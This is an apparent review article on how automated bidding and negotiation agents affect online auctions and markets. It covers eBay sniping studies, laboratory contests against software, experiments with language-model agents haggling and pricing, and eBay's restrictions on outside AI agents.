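The sessions against computers took place two weeks after those against people, so something other than the opponent could have differed. The auctions also used sealed bids, which rules out the back-and-forth in which people most often get carried away. If the effect carries over to real sites, sellers would earn less when buyers know their rivals use software, even if the software bids exactly as a person would. Manual bidders would avoid some purchases they would have regretted, but also lose some auctions they should have won.

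### A contest in which the loser pays too

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, used a live contest to separate the effect of the opponent from the effect of how it was described. They recruited 1,395 people in the United Kingdom and formed 1,033 pairs, each made up of either two people or a person and an AI agent. Each pair played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points.

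The contest was an all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay their own bid but only the higher bidder gets the prize. Either player could raise the leading bid by 5 points at any time, and only the player who was behind could end the round, by giving up or by doing nothing for ten seconds. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the leading bid is 100 and yours is 95. If you stop, you lose 95 points. If you bid 105 and the other player stops, you lose only 5, so you raise. The other player faces the same choice, and the bidding can climb far above what the prize is worth. In 14.2% of pairs, the average closing price over the 30 rounds was above 100.

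Ferraz and Houf trained both AI agents on about 104,000 decisions by 206 pairs of people. One agent imitated typical play. The other gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well, and Ferraz and Houf described it to participants as an AI "trained to play optimally". Both agents paused before bidding so that they would not be faster than people, but they were slower, taking a median of 1.07 seconds compared with 0.68 for human opponents. Neither agent learned during the contest.

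Before playing, each person read one of nine descriptions of their opponent. Some stated the opponent's type, others gave an even chance of two types, and one said only that there was "an opponent". All the descriptions were true, so a person who read that the opponent was human did face a human. But most types of opponent appeared under several descriptions, so Ferraz and Houf could estimate the two effects separately. In pairs of people who read only that they had an opponent, the estimated median price was 56.2 points. The table shows changes from that price.

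| | Change in median price, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Read that the opponent was or might be human | +6.7 | 1.0 to 12.3 |
| Read that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | −15.8 to −1.8 |
| Read that it was or might be an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | not significant |
| Read that it was or might be "an AI" | −3.2 | not significant |
| Faced the imitating agent | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.7 |
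| Faced the optimising agent | −9.3 | −15.6 to −3.0 |

By these estimates, the typical price is about 63 when two people know they are playing a person, and about 38 when someone knows they are playing the optimising agent.

The descriptions changed how often people raised their own bid again while already ahead, but not how often they responded after falling behind. The comparison group raised their own bids this way about 1.2 times a round. People did so 0.6 times more often if they read that the opponent might be human, and 0.7 times less often if they read that it might be an optimising machine. Ferraz and Houf suggest that a possible human rival makes people want to press their advantage, while doing so against an optimising machine seems pointless, but they did not test this explanation directly.

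The description affected people even though many did not believe it by the end. After the last round, 61.4% of the people who had read that their opponent was certainly human guessed that it was an AI, though they may have believed the description at first. The description's effect matters for disclosure rules because the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI but does not prescribe the wording.

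Despite the lower prices, both players finished with a positive total in only 5.1% of the pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9% of the pairs of people. Two players can both finish ahead by taking turns winning at a low price. If the bids are 10 and 5, for example, the winner gains 90 points and the other player loses 5. The agents had little opportunity to learn this, because both players finished ahead in only 28 of the 206 pairs in their training data.

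Ferraz and Houf counted a pair towards the 5.1% only if the agent also finished ahead, and the typical agent did not, so the figure should not be read as software profiting at people's expense. The median total was −85 points for the optimising agent and −102 for the imitating one. Some optimising agents did very well, which raised their average to 171.

The agents' programming also affected how people bid. An agent never stopped bidding when it was only 5 points behind, so a person could win a round only by raising twice in a row. People facing agents did raise more often while ahead, perhaps also because the slower agents gave them more time. They might not do this against software that bids faster or stops bidding sooner.

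An all-pay auction is only partly like an ordinary sale. The loser of an eBay auction pays nothing, so a bidder who has reached $95 can stop without losing $95, and avoids the trap that drives the price above 100 points in the experiment. The descriptions worked mainly through raises by the player who was ahead, but on eBay a leading bidder who enters a higher maximum does not raise the price. Pairs in the experiment also met 30 times, enough to learn to take turns, while eBay bidders may never meet again.

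The stakes were also low, with a 100-point prize worth 20 pence. People with a negative total got no bonus, so overbidding cost them less than it would have with their own money. The direction of the effect may carry over to incremental bidders, since Teubner and colleagues also found lower bids against computers in a different kind of auction. A bidder who enters a true maximum in a second-price auction, however, has no reason to care whether the rival is a person or a computer.

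### People against software in a trading market

Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001) at IBM ran the first laboratory market in which people traded alongside software, described in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*. As on stock exchanges, buyers could post bids and sellers could post offers at any time, and a trade took place when a bid met an offer. According to Foresight Institute's *Software agents make better commodities traders*, six people and six agents took part, half of them as buyers and half as sellers.

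IBM tested two kinds of agent. The first, ZIP, aims for a profit margin on each trade and adjusts it in response to market activity. With a 10% margin, a ZIP seller with a minimum price of $2.00 asks for $2.20, and a ZIP buyer with a maximum of $2.00 offers $1.80. The second kind uses recent trades to estimate how likely the other side is to accept each price, and quotes the price with the highest expected gain. Software can react much faster than people, so the researchers made the agents pause between actions for about one second in the fast version and about five seconds in the slow one.

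The agents did better than the people in all six experiments. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a 2011 review for the UK government by Marco De Luca, Dave Cliff and others, reports an average surplus of 10,381 for the agents and 7,358 for the people, a difference of 41%. This overstates the gap in skill, because the agents could expect to earn more to begin with. On average, the agents earned 102.6% of what they would have earned if every trade had taken place at the competitive price, and the people earned 87.6% of theirs.

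People earned 12.4% less than they would have at the competitive price, and agents earned 2.6% more. The agents' gain was only about a quarter of the people's loss. The rest went to no one, which can happen when profitable trades do not take place or when the wrong people trade. In this market, software took surplus from people, but people lost more through failed trades than through bad prices.

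Prices also stayed well away from the competitive level. Das and colleagues had not expected this, because prices in earlier markets with only people or only agents had settled close to that level. The result fits the camera auction, where the price was lowest when only some bidders had agents. But a market with six buyers and six sellers differs from a single-seller auction, and the evidence comes from only six sessions.

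De Luca and Cliff repeated the experiment ten years later. They again found that agents beat people, and that a newer IBM agent did better than ZIP. Cliff had designed ZIP, so he was not an independent evaluator, but the result went against his own design. Their second paper, *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, reported that a still newer agent outperformed both. *Why Robots Failed* found that people could beat agents in some circumstances if the agents handled one order at a time, but never beat agents that could handle several.

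Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt ran 18 sessions of a similar market, some with only people and others that also included simple agents that looked for price differences to exploit. The market was less efficient when people did not know about the agents than when they did, and also less efficient than with only people. Grossklags and Schmidt warn that results varied widely between sessions, so one session of each type is not enough to rely on. That warning applies to IBM's experiment, which had only one session with the slow agents.

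### Full adoption and longer periods

Everyone who tested an agent on eBay did so when few other bidders had one. Auctions in the DVD experiment had about three rivals each, of whom an average of 0.24 bid in the last minute. By Gray and Reiley's figures, eSnipe had about 50,000 registered users in 2004, when eBay had 65 million. Adding one more agent to such a market measures the advantage of being among the first to have one, but can't show what the price would be if every rival had one too. Only eBay could easily test that, for example by giving every bidder in some product categories a sniping tool and comparing prices with those in other categories.

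The field experiments also held sellers' behaviour fixed. Ely and Hossain's auctions started within six weeks of each other, too little time for sellers to respond to lower prices by raising their opening prices, moving to a site with a soft close or abandoning auctions. Bidders can adapt too. In the laboratory, people learned within 18 auctions to bid close to their true value. If eBay bidders did the same, snipers would have fewer incremental bidders to exploit.

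Agents could also improve in ways that none of the eBay tests covered. Ely and Hossain assigned their bids to auctions without looking for the best deal. They point out that a sniper could watch many auctions for the same film and bid only in the one that looked likely to close lowest. An agent that did this for one buyer would gain more than 18 cents, but if many agents did it, they would all bid in the same auction.

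## Controlled experiments with agents of unequal quality

When A, B and C all had sniping agents, the camera sold for $90, the competitive price. Their agents were equally good, because entering a stored maximum in the last seconds takes little skill. Agents that haggle or decide how much to bid can differ a great deal in quality. If everyone has an agent, the advantage people once got from having one could go to those with better agents.

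Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the office chat program, and nobody could step in until trading ended.

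Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model. Participants didn't know how the runs differed or which one would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

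In the mixed runs, people completed 2.07 more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku. Anthropic also compared sales of the same item across runs and found that Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each effect is about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05, which some expensive items raised above the median of $12. One buyer bought the same broken folding bike for $65 from an Opus agent in one run and for $38 from a Haiku agent in another.

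The price differences are transfers between buyers and sellers. The extra deals could reflect a worse problem, because a missed sale benefits nobody. But an item offered by an Opus agent was only about seven percentage points more likely to sell, and the difference was not statistically significant. The weaker agents may have missed good trades, or they may only have lost them to stronger agents.

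People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants saw the results of all four runs and rated the deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. Chance could easily produce that split, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference.

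The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and some told their agents to be nice. The stakes were small and both models came from one company, which sells the better one at a higher price. Anthropic also points out that it randomized the agents but not the deals. If Opus agents were better at finding promising deals, the price estimates overstate their skill at haggling.

### Weaker models, different makers and different instructions

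Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated haggling over electronics, vehicles and real estate. In their baseline deals, a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, played both sides. Buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than in the baseline, and sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less. The seller's loss is measured as a share of the price, so it is a larger share of the profit. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages probably reflect house sales more than laptop sales.

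Some weak models also ignored their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Other buyer agents told the seller their budget and then accepted a price above the list price. Agents with larger budgets also bargained less hard, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the most generous budget than at the tightest. In effect, these agents treated the budget as the item's value, so their users paid more.

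These models are now old, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that weaker models still made such errors. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated wholesale contracts 9,840 times. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

Agents that avoided losses did not always get a large share of the gains. When selling to top models from other companies, Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains, while Google's kept 48%. Stronger models got more than weaker ones from the same company, and swapping the two between buyer and seller shifted the split by roughly 17 percentage points. Swapping two companies' top models shifted it by 7 to 18 points. Changing only the buyer's model could have a much smaller effect. With GPT-5.2 selling, a GPT-5.2 buyer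 got 37.9% of the gains and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so its results may not carry over to a market with agents from several companies.

Users can also differ in how well they instruct the same agent. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on their agents' share of the $4,000.

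Everyone had the same goal, but the results varied at least as much as when people haggled over the car themselves. The instructions explained about 63% of the variation. Characteristics of the people who wrote them, such as gender and personality, explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to do what one wants "machine fluency". They found that better models made "not much of a difference".

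Project Deal produced nearly the opposite result. The choice of model affected outcomes, but telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. However, Anthropic tested only that one feature of the instructions, and its participants gave a short interview instead of writing and testing a full strategy. It also compared a company's best model with its smallest, and a smaller gap in quality might have mattered less than the instructions.

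### Sealed offers from leading models

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues at the payment company Visa, 2026) describes Bazaar, a benchmark that is closer to bidding than haggling is. A language model runs a shop that competes for 24 customers with three shops run by simple programs. In each round, every shop sends each customer a sealed offer of a version of the product at a set price. The customer takes the offer with the largest gap between value and price, and the winning shop receives the price it offered. This is a first-price auction with the roles reversed. A lower price wins more often but earns less when it wins, just as a higher bid does for a buyer.

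The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting, made 32.1% of the greatest possible profit. That maximum assumes a shop that knows every customer's preferences and every rival's offer, which no real bidder does, so the differences between models are more informative. Opus 4.6 earned $2,976 over about 79 rounds. GPT-5.4 earned $266 without extended reasoning and $1,936 at high effort. A simple learning program with no language model earned $1,426, which beat six of the eleven models. Newer versions were not always better. Opus 4.7 made 10% of the possible profit at a setting where Opus 4.6 made 29.5%.

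Gemini 3.1 Pro won more of its auctions than Opus 4.6 (77.9% against 67.8%), but Opus 4.6 earned more in total because it charged more per sale.

Who benefits from an agent's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. A shop that charges too much loses the sale to a rival, while one that charges too little gives the customer the difference. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost $7,703 from missed sales and $3,054 from underpricing. At high effort, it lost $1,570 and $5,058. In a first-price auction with competing buyers, the equivalent of underpricing is bidding too high, and the seller gets the difference.

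### Which auction rules make quality matter

Suppose two people bid for a watch in a sealed auction. One values it at $50 and has an agent that can predict the other bid exactly. The other bidder values it at $60 and has an ordinary agent.

Under the second-price rule, the ordinary agent bids $60. To win, the excellent agent would have to bid more than $60 and pay $60 for a watch worth $50 to its user. Its prediction therefore gives it no advantage, and the ordinary agent's user gets the watch for $50.

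Under the first-price rule, both agents might bid half their user's value, which was the best plan in the earlier example with values spread evenly from $0 to $100. The ordinary agent's $30 bid would then beat the excellent agent's $25. But the excellent agent predicts the $30 bid, bids a cent more and wins.

| | Surplus of the excellent agent's user | Surplus of the ordinary agent's user | Seller receives |
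|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, with or without prediction | $0 | $10 | $50 |
| First-price, no prediction | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| First-price, with prediction | $20 | $0 | $30 |

The better agent takes $30 from the rival user and gains only $20 for its own user, because the watch goes to the person who values it less. The seller receives the same amount either way. No agent can predict rivals perfectly, but one that has seen thousands of similar auctions can predict them better than one that has seen ten. The same skill helps in haggling, since a buyer who can tell how low the seller will go has no reason to offer more.

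In a second-price auction for one item, by contrast, no agent can do better than a simple program that bids its user's true value, and language models sometimes do worse. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found that GPT-4o planned to bid below value about as often in second-price auctions as in first-price ones. It bid 82% of value on average in first-price auctions and 88% in second-price auctions, where it should have bid 100%. With values between $0 and $49, the open model Gemma 3 bid $5.30 too low on average. The shortfall fell to $0.30 when the price rose step by step and the model only had to decide whether to stay in.

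Stronger models bid close to their true value without such help. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a test under rules that reward honest bidding. A small Llama model bid its exact value in one of 30 runs, and a newer one did so in all 30. A user with a weak model can avoid the problem by having a fixed program place the bid, as eBay's proxy and the sniping services already do.

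The fixed program still needs to be given the right value, and judging what an item is worth does take skill. Shah and colleagues tested auctions in which the item is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only a rough estimate of its value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate tends to be too high. This problem is known as the winner's curse, and a sensible bidder allows for it by bidding less. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly when it knew the value, but in these auctions it missed the ideal bid by an average of 14.8% in the second-price format and 30.2% in the first-price format.

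Shopping tests support the same conclusion. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models made 6,156 shopping runs and fell for an obviously fake deal in 37% of them, though Claude Opus never did. A user whose agent values a $40 watch at $200 can overpay under any auction rule.

An agent also has to find the right listing. Visa had AI agents shop for goods such as televisions and laptops, and they failed almost half the time (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). Gemini and Muse agents scored highest.

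When more than one copy is for sale, the better agent is the one that better forecasts later prices, even if every auction uses the second-price rule. Suppose A, who values the camera at $100, could buy an identical one tomorrow for $70. Waiting would give A a surplus of $30, so A shouldn't pay more than $70 today. An agent that bids $100 might win today at $85, leaving A only $15.

Finally, an agent must keep its user's maximum secret. In the simulations by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, sellers who learned a buyer's budget set their prices around it. On an auction site, a dishonest seller who learned a bidder's maximum could have an accomplice bid just below it, and the second-price rule would then protect the bidder no better than haggling.

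### Whether good, cheap agents could narrow existing gaps

Buyers differed in skill long before they had agents. On eBay, the incremental bidders whom snipers could beat tended to be less experienced. A free agent that enters the bidder's true maximum at the right moment gets a newcomer the same result an expert would get. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues likewise expect agents to make it much easier to search and negotiate, which would help most where people now don't bother to do either.

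The experiments support this only in part. In Project Deal, people who wanted to be kind to their colleagues did about as well as people who wanted to drive a hard bargain, so the agents may have evened out a difference that matters when people haggle in person. But in the used-car experiment, giving everyone an agent did not make results more equal. Some links between personal traits and results were the reverse of those among people haggling for themselves, so agents changed who did well. A direct test would have the same people haggle with and without an agent, to see whether the worst hagglers gained the most.

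Running Gemini 3.1 Pro through one Bazaar game cost $186 and running Opus 4.6 cost $890, but their profits were not statistically distinguishable. A game has roughly 1,900 auctions, so Gemini cost about 10 cents an auction and Opus about 47 cents. Ely and Hossain gained about 18 cents a DVD by sniping, so for small purchases a simple sniping program could leave the buyer better off than a leading language model.

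Pattison and colleagues concede that unequal agents could let people with more resources dominate others. They mention two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability. Credentials would work badly in an auction, because excluding strong agents also excludes their users' bids and can lower the price the seller receives. A second-price rule removes the reward for predicting rivals' bids without excluding anyone, but it doesn't help a user whose agent misjudges what the item is worth.

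## Records from consumer auction sites

eBay's own records show what losing bidders do after an auction closes, which is when an experiment on the site ends. Backus and colleagues, all four affiliated with eBay's research labs, followed newcomers for a year after their first auction. Their study is the main evidence that snipers harm manual bidders.

### Newcomers who lose the lead in the last three seconds

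The records cover the more than 2.2 million people who placed their first eBay bid between October 2009 and October 2011 and lost. Of these, 705,957 led their auction with five minutes left. Backus and colleagues call a newcomer "sniped" if a rival took the lead in the last three seconds, too late for a person to bid again. The comparison group also led with five minutes left but lost the lead earlier in those five minutes. Both groups led and then lost, so any difference in their later behavior should come from how they lost.

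They chose newcomers because newcomers are still learning what to expect from the site. Veterans who hate sniping may have already left, and the veterans who remain may enjoy it.

Many people on eBay seem to hold back part of their maximum, which leaves them open to sniping. Bidders placed more than one bid in an auction 29% of the time and five or more 4.4% of the time, though some had probably changed their minds about the item. More than 30% of auctions had a bid in the last ten seconds.

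About 49% of the newcomers did not bid in another eBay auction during the following year, so many leave even without being sniped. The table shows how much higher that share was among sniped newcomers. It covers only people who were still the highest bidder with one minute left.

| Comparison of sniped newcomers with other losers | Rise in the share who did not return, in percentage points |
|---|---|
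| No adjustment | 3.3 |
| Adjusted for the size and timing of the newcomer's bid | 3.5 |
| Also adjusted for product category | 1.4 |
| Only products with more than ten auctions | 1.0 (not significant) |
| The same products, allowing for differences between them | 3.8 |

Adjusting for category cuts the estimate by more than half. Snipers won ticket auctions more than twice as often as craft auctions, and ticket buyers may differ from craft buyers in how often they come back.

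The result also depends on the three-second cutoff. When Backus and colleagues counted everyone who lost the lead in the last six seconds as sniped, the effect disappeared. They conclude that newcomers react only when they have no time to reply. This fits the theory, since a bidder who had entered a true maximum would not bid again, however much time was left. But they chose three seconds partly because the curve in their data bent there, which probably inflates the estimate.

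The abstract gives the effect as "between 4 and 18 percent", but the text gives it in percentage points. About 51% of newcomers return, so a drop of 3.5 percentage points in that rate reduces the number who return by about 7%, and a drop of 18 points reduces it by about 35%.

### Bots that bid while people sleep

The 18-point figure comes from a second method, which Backus and colleagues used because they suspected that the simple comparison understates the harm. Sniping is more common in auctions with few bidders. The items in these auctions are often hard to find elsewhere, so bidders have a good reason to return to eBay even if they are sniped.

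They got around this by using time zones. An eBay auction closes at the same moment across the United States, but the local time differs. Sniping's share of bids is highest in the middle of the night, when most people are asleep and the bots are still running. At 10 p.m. in New York it is 7 p.m. in San Francisco, and plenty of manual bidders are awake to overtake a newcomer well before the close. At 10 p.m. in San Francisco it is 1 a.m. in New York, so fewer people are bidding and the newcomer is more likely to keep the lead until a bot takes it in the last seconds.

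A West Coast newcomer whose auction closed at midnight local time had almost a 15% chance of being sniped, compared with roughly 8% for one on the East Coast. If bidders on the two coasts are otherwise alike, any difference in how many return must come from sniping. Economists would then call a bidder's coast an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects whether bidders return only by changing their chance of being sniped.

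Without further adjustments, this method gives a rise of about 40 percentage points in the share of sniped newcomers who do not return. Adjusting for category reduces the estimate to about 28 points, and also adjusting for the size and timing of bids reduces it to 15. In the most restricted sample it is about 18 points, the figure that Backus and colleagues emphasize.

These numbers rest on small differences. The gap in sniping at midnight is about seven points, so an effect of 18 points would make West Coast losers only about 1.3 points less likely to return than East Coast ones. A one-point difference between the coasts for some other reason would change the estimate by most of its size. The assumption is also open to doubt, because the number of people awake also affects how many rivals a newcomer meets and how high prices go, and either could influence whether someone comes back.

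Another weakness of the 18-point estimate is that it comes only from auctions run by power sellers, eBay's label for large, well-rated sellers. In the simple comparison, sniped newcomers in those auctions were about four points *more* likely to return than other losers, perhaps because power sellers offer common goods, so a loser can easily try again. The 18-point estimate therefore implies that sniping drives many newcomers away from these auctions, while the simple comparison shows no such effect. The records are good evidence that sniping puts off some newcomers, but they don't reliably show how many.

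### A sudden loss after a long lead

Bidders can also lose without warning when another buyer pays the "Buy It Now" price included in some eBay auctions, which ends the auction and cancels all the bids. A later paper by the same team, *Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2022), found that new bidders who were leading when this happened were 6 percentage points more likely to leave the marketplace for each extra day they had led.

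Backus and colleagues found no such effect among losers who had already seen higher rival bids, and experienced bidders reacted less. They attribute the pattern to disappointment. The longer people lead, the more they expect to win and the worse a sudden loss feels.

No sniper or bot took part in these losses, so the follow-up can't confirm the 2015 estimates, but it makes their direction more believable. It also suggests that software itself is not the cause, since a person who snipes by hand would disappoint a newcomer just as much. Agents matter because they let bidders place last-second bids easily and reliably at any hour.

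Newcomers can also be disappointed without losing surplus. On average, a losing newcomer's bid was 75% of the winner's maximum, so the typical loser would have had to bid about a third more to win. Some would have bid that much, but the records don't show which ones. Those who would have stopped short of the winner's maximum lost nothing financially, although they may have left for good.

### What a lost newcomer costs sellers and the site

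Suppose B leaves eBay after losing the camera auction to A's agent. A month later, someone else sells the same camera to bidders with the same values, who all bid up to their limits. It sells for $60 instead of the $90 it would have sold for with B there, so the next winner saves $30. The second seller, who had nothing to do with the first auction, loses $26.02, and eBay loses $3.98 from its 13.25% fee. If B had valued the camera most, it would also go to someone who valued it less.

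Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on people outside the deal that caused it. The sniper has no reason to take it into account, and the seller in the first auction can't prevent it.

eBay would lose less if newcomers who gave up on auctions went on buying at its fixed prices, and many users do make that switch. But when Backus and colleagues counted fixed-price purchases as a return, the curve looked almost identical. Some sniped newcomers therefore seem to leave eBay altogether.

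Backus and colleagues argue that small changes in how many newcomers stay can greatly affect a site's long-term size. Their figures suggest sniping is a smaller problem, at least in the first auction. Over the two years, about 50,000 newcomers lost the lead in the last three seconds. If sniping raised the share of them who left by 3.5 percentage points, it drove away about 1,800 people. An 18-point rise would mean about 9,000, or 0.4% of the 2.2 million newcomers who lost their first auction. The true total would be higher because snipers also beat people in their second and third auctions, which the study doesn't cover.

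### Closing rules and what sellers earn

Ockenfels and Roth compared eBay with Amazon's old auctions, which had a soft close. They found that a much larger share of bids arrived in the closing seconds on eBay. With experience, bidders bid later on eBay but earlier on Amazon. People apparently learned to snipe where it helped them, but the comparison covers the timing of bids, not prices. The two sites also differed in what they sold and who used them.

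Sellers on Yahoo's auction site could choose a hard or soft close, so the two rules can be compared within one site. Glover and Raviv (2012), in *Revenue non-equivalence between auctions with soft and hard closing mechanisms*, found that items sold for $25 to $44 (13% to 20%) more with a soft close, which implies a typical price of about $200. They offer sniping as one possible explanation. With a soft close, a site charging eBay's 13.25% fee would earn an extra $3.31 to $5.83 per sale.

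This 13% to 20% gap is several times larger than the 2.3% to 2.9% that sellers lost to the sniper in Ely and Hossain's experiment. This may be partly because the experiment added one sniper to auctions that often already had others, whereas a closing rule changes how everyone bids. But the Yahoo sellers chose their own closing rule, and those who chose a soft close may also have written better listings or had better reputations. Sniping alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

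Simulated markets avoid that problem because only the ending rule differs between them. Duffy and Ünver (2007) let artificial bidders compete in a long series of auctions and revised their strategies with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the strategies that do best. The bidders came to bid late under a hard close and early under a soft one, as people do, and hard-close auctions brought in less revenue. These simulations are closer to full adoption than the field data because every bidder was a program that adapted to the others. The result suggests that a market full of learning agents would not by itself raise hard-close revenue to the soft-close level.

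Sellers can also adapt by setting higher reserve prices (the lowest price at which they will sell). Tsuchihashi (2009), in *Sequential Internet Auctions with Different Ending Rules*, predicts that they do so under a hard close, and finds that auctions of Nintendo's DS Lite console on Yahoo Japan fit this prediction. A higher reserve keeps snipers from winning very cheaply, but it also leaves more items unsold, and comparisons of selling prices do not count those items. Manual bidders may then face higher opening prices because of snipers they never bid against.

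A soft close does not eliminate sniping. Cao, Sha and colleagues (2019) compared a large set of auctions on eBay with auctions on Overstock, a site with a soft close. Sniping was prominent on both. On Overstock it clustered just before the period in which a new high bid would extend the auction, and its effect on revenue was significantly stronger than on eBay. This is surprising, because rivals then have the whole closing period to respond. Such bids presumably succeed against people who aren't watching. An agent can place them as easily as last-second bids, so the camera example, in which a soft close removes the agent's advantage entirely, applies only when rivals are paying attention.

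### An agent that protects its user from sunk costs

In pay-per-bid auctions, also called penny auctions, bidders pay a fixed fee for every bid, including losing ones. Each bid puts the bidder in the lead, and the leader wins if nobody else bids within a short period. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* analyses 166,000 such auctions with a fee of $0.75. At that fee, 200 bids on an item worth $100 bring the site $150 in fees alone. The site's average profit margin was above 50%.

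A bidder who has paid for 40 bids has lost $30 whether or not they bid again, so the $30 should not affect the next decision. But people keep bidding because they have already spent so much, a mistake known as the sunk-cost fallacy. According to the study, margins are high because bidders make this mistake and learn to correct it only slowly.

Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman (2015), in *Beating Irrationality*, studied about 7,000 pay-per-bid auctions in which people could delegate their bidding to an automated agent. They looked at the time, effort and emotion people had invested, as well as money. People who had invested more time, effort and emotion were more likely to make a decision afterwards that made no economic sense. This effect was less than half as likely among people who delegated their bidding. Herrmann (2014), in *On Consumer Purchasing Behavior in Electronic Markets*, describes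 such decisions as impulse purchases.

People who spend an evening clicking have much more to justify than people whose software clicks for them, and this, rather than better bidding, explains the agent's effect. However, people chose whether to use the agent, and those who did may have been calmer to begin with. The agent also spends the user's money on each bid, and the finding covers only what people did after the bidding, not whether they saved on fees.

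The user can gain from this without any rival losing, but the site may lose. Herrmann points out that an auction site has to weigh the satisfaction of customers who use agents against the profit it makes when people get carried away, and that ordinary auction sites face the same choice, since bidders who become attached to an item place more and higher bids. A buyer who gives a sniping service a maximum on Monday and forgets about it can't raise that maximum in the excitement of Sunday's close. If many buyers did this, prices would fall by whatever amount excitement now adds, and some of what sellers and the site lost would be money that buyers would have regretted spending.

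### Soft close or sealed bids

A soft close helps manual bidders who are at their screens when a late bid arrives. It should also help the site keep newcomers, because those who leave disappointed are the ones who didn't see a higher bid in time to answer it. Sellers gain if the Yahoo results carry over. Sniping agents no longer give their users a timing advantage. Experts lose a way to hide what they know about an item and may stop bidding.

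Extending an auction after a late bid helps sleeping bidders least, because an agent can answer every extension and they can't, and bots win most often at night. People can still enter their true maximum in the site's proxy bidding system before going to bed, which works under any closing rule. The newcomers who left eBay after losing to a last-second bid seem to be those who had not understood this, so a clearer explanation on the bidding page might help them as much as a new rule would.

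With sealed bids, no bidder would be shown as leading, so nobody could spend six days expecting to win and then be disappointed. The timing of a bid would also stop mattering. But in the laboratory, beginners bid too low in sealed auctions and sellers earned the least, so sealed bids would do little for the people the change would be meant to protect.

Ockenfels and Roth's proposal to count late bids together after the close would not help newcomers who had led all week, because they would still lose to bids they never saw.

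### eBay's rules on outside agents

eBay has kept its hard close and restricts outside software instead. In late 2025 it added a policy to its robots.txt file, in which a website tells automated visitors what they may do. According to Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025), the file is advisory, so it depends on the bots' cooperation. A separate file for shopping carts shuts out every bot except Google's. eBay later added blocks against bots from Perplexity, Anthropic, Amazon and a few others.

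The user agreement that took effect in February 2026 made the policy a contract term. It covers buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review", as quoted by Value Added Resource.

eBay's stated reasons are general. In a statement quoted in CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, the company wrote that its rules "keep interactions predictable and safe", protect buyers and sellers, and let it apply safeguards and usage limits. In November, after Meta's agent Muse lost access to listings, a spokesperson said that eBay had restricted agents in certain cases, including unauthorised scraping and training on its data. Apetrei reports that eBay did not explain why Muse in particular lost access, and that it is in talks with potential partners. None of these statements mentions sniping or auction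 prices.

*eBay CEO Jamie Iannone's playbook embraces Gen Z and a cautious approach* (Brady, 2026) suggests that agents that buy on customers' behalf could disrupt marketplaces like eBay, and that this may be why eBay banned them. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* (2026) reads the ban as an attempt to stop bots from outpacing human buyers or scalping (buying goods to resell at a higher price). Juozas Kaziukėnas, an e-commerce analyst, told Modern Retail that every retailer will accept AI companies that agree to a partnership and refuse the rest.

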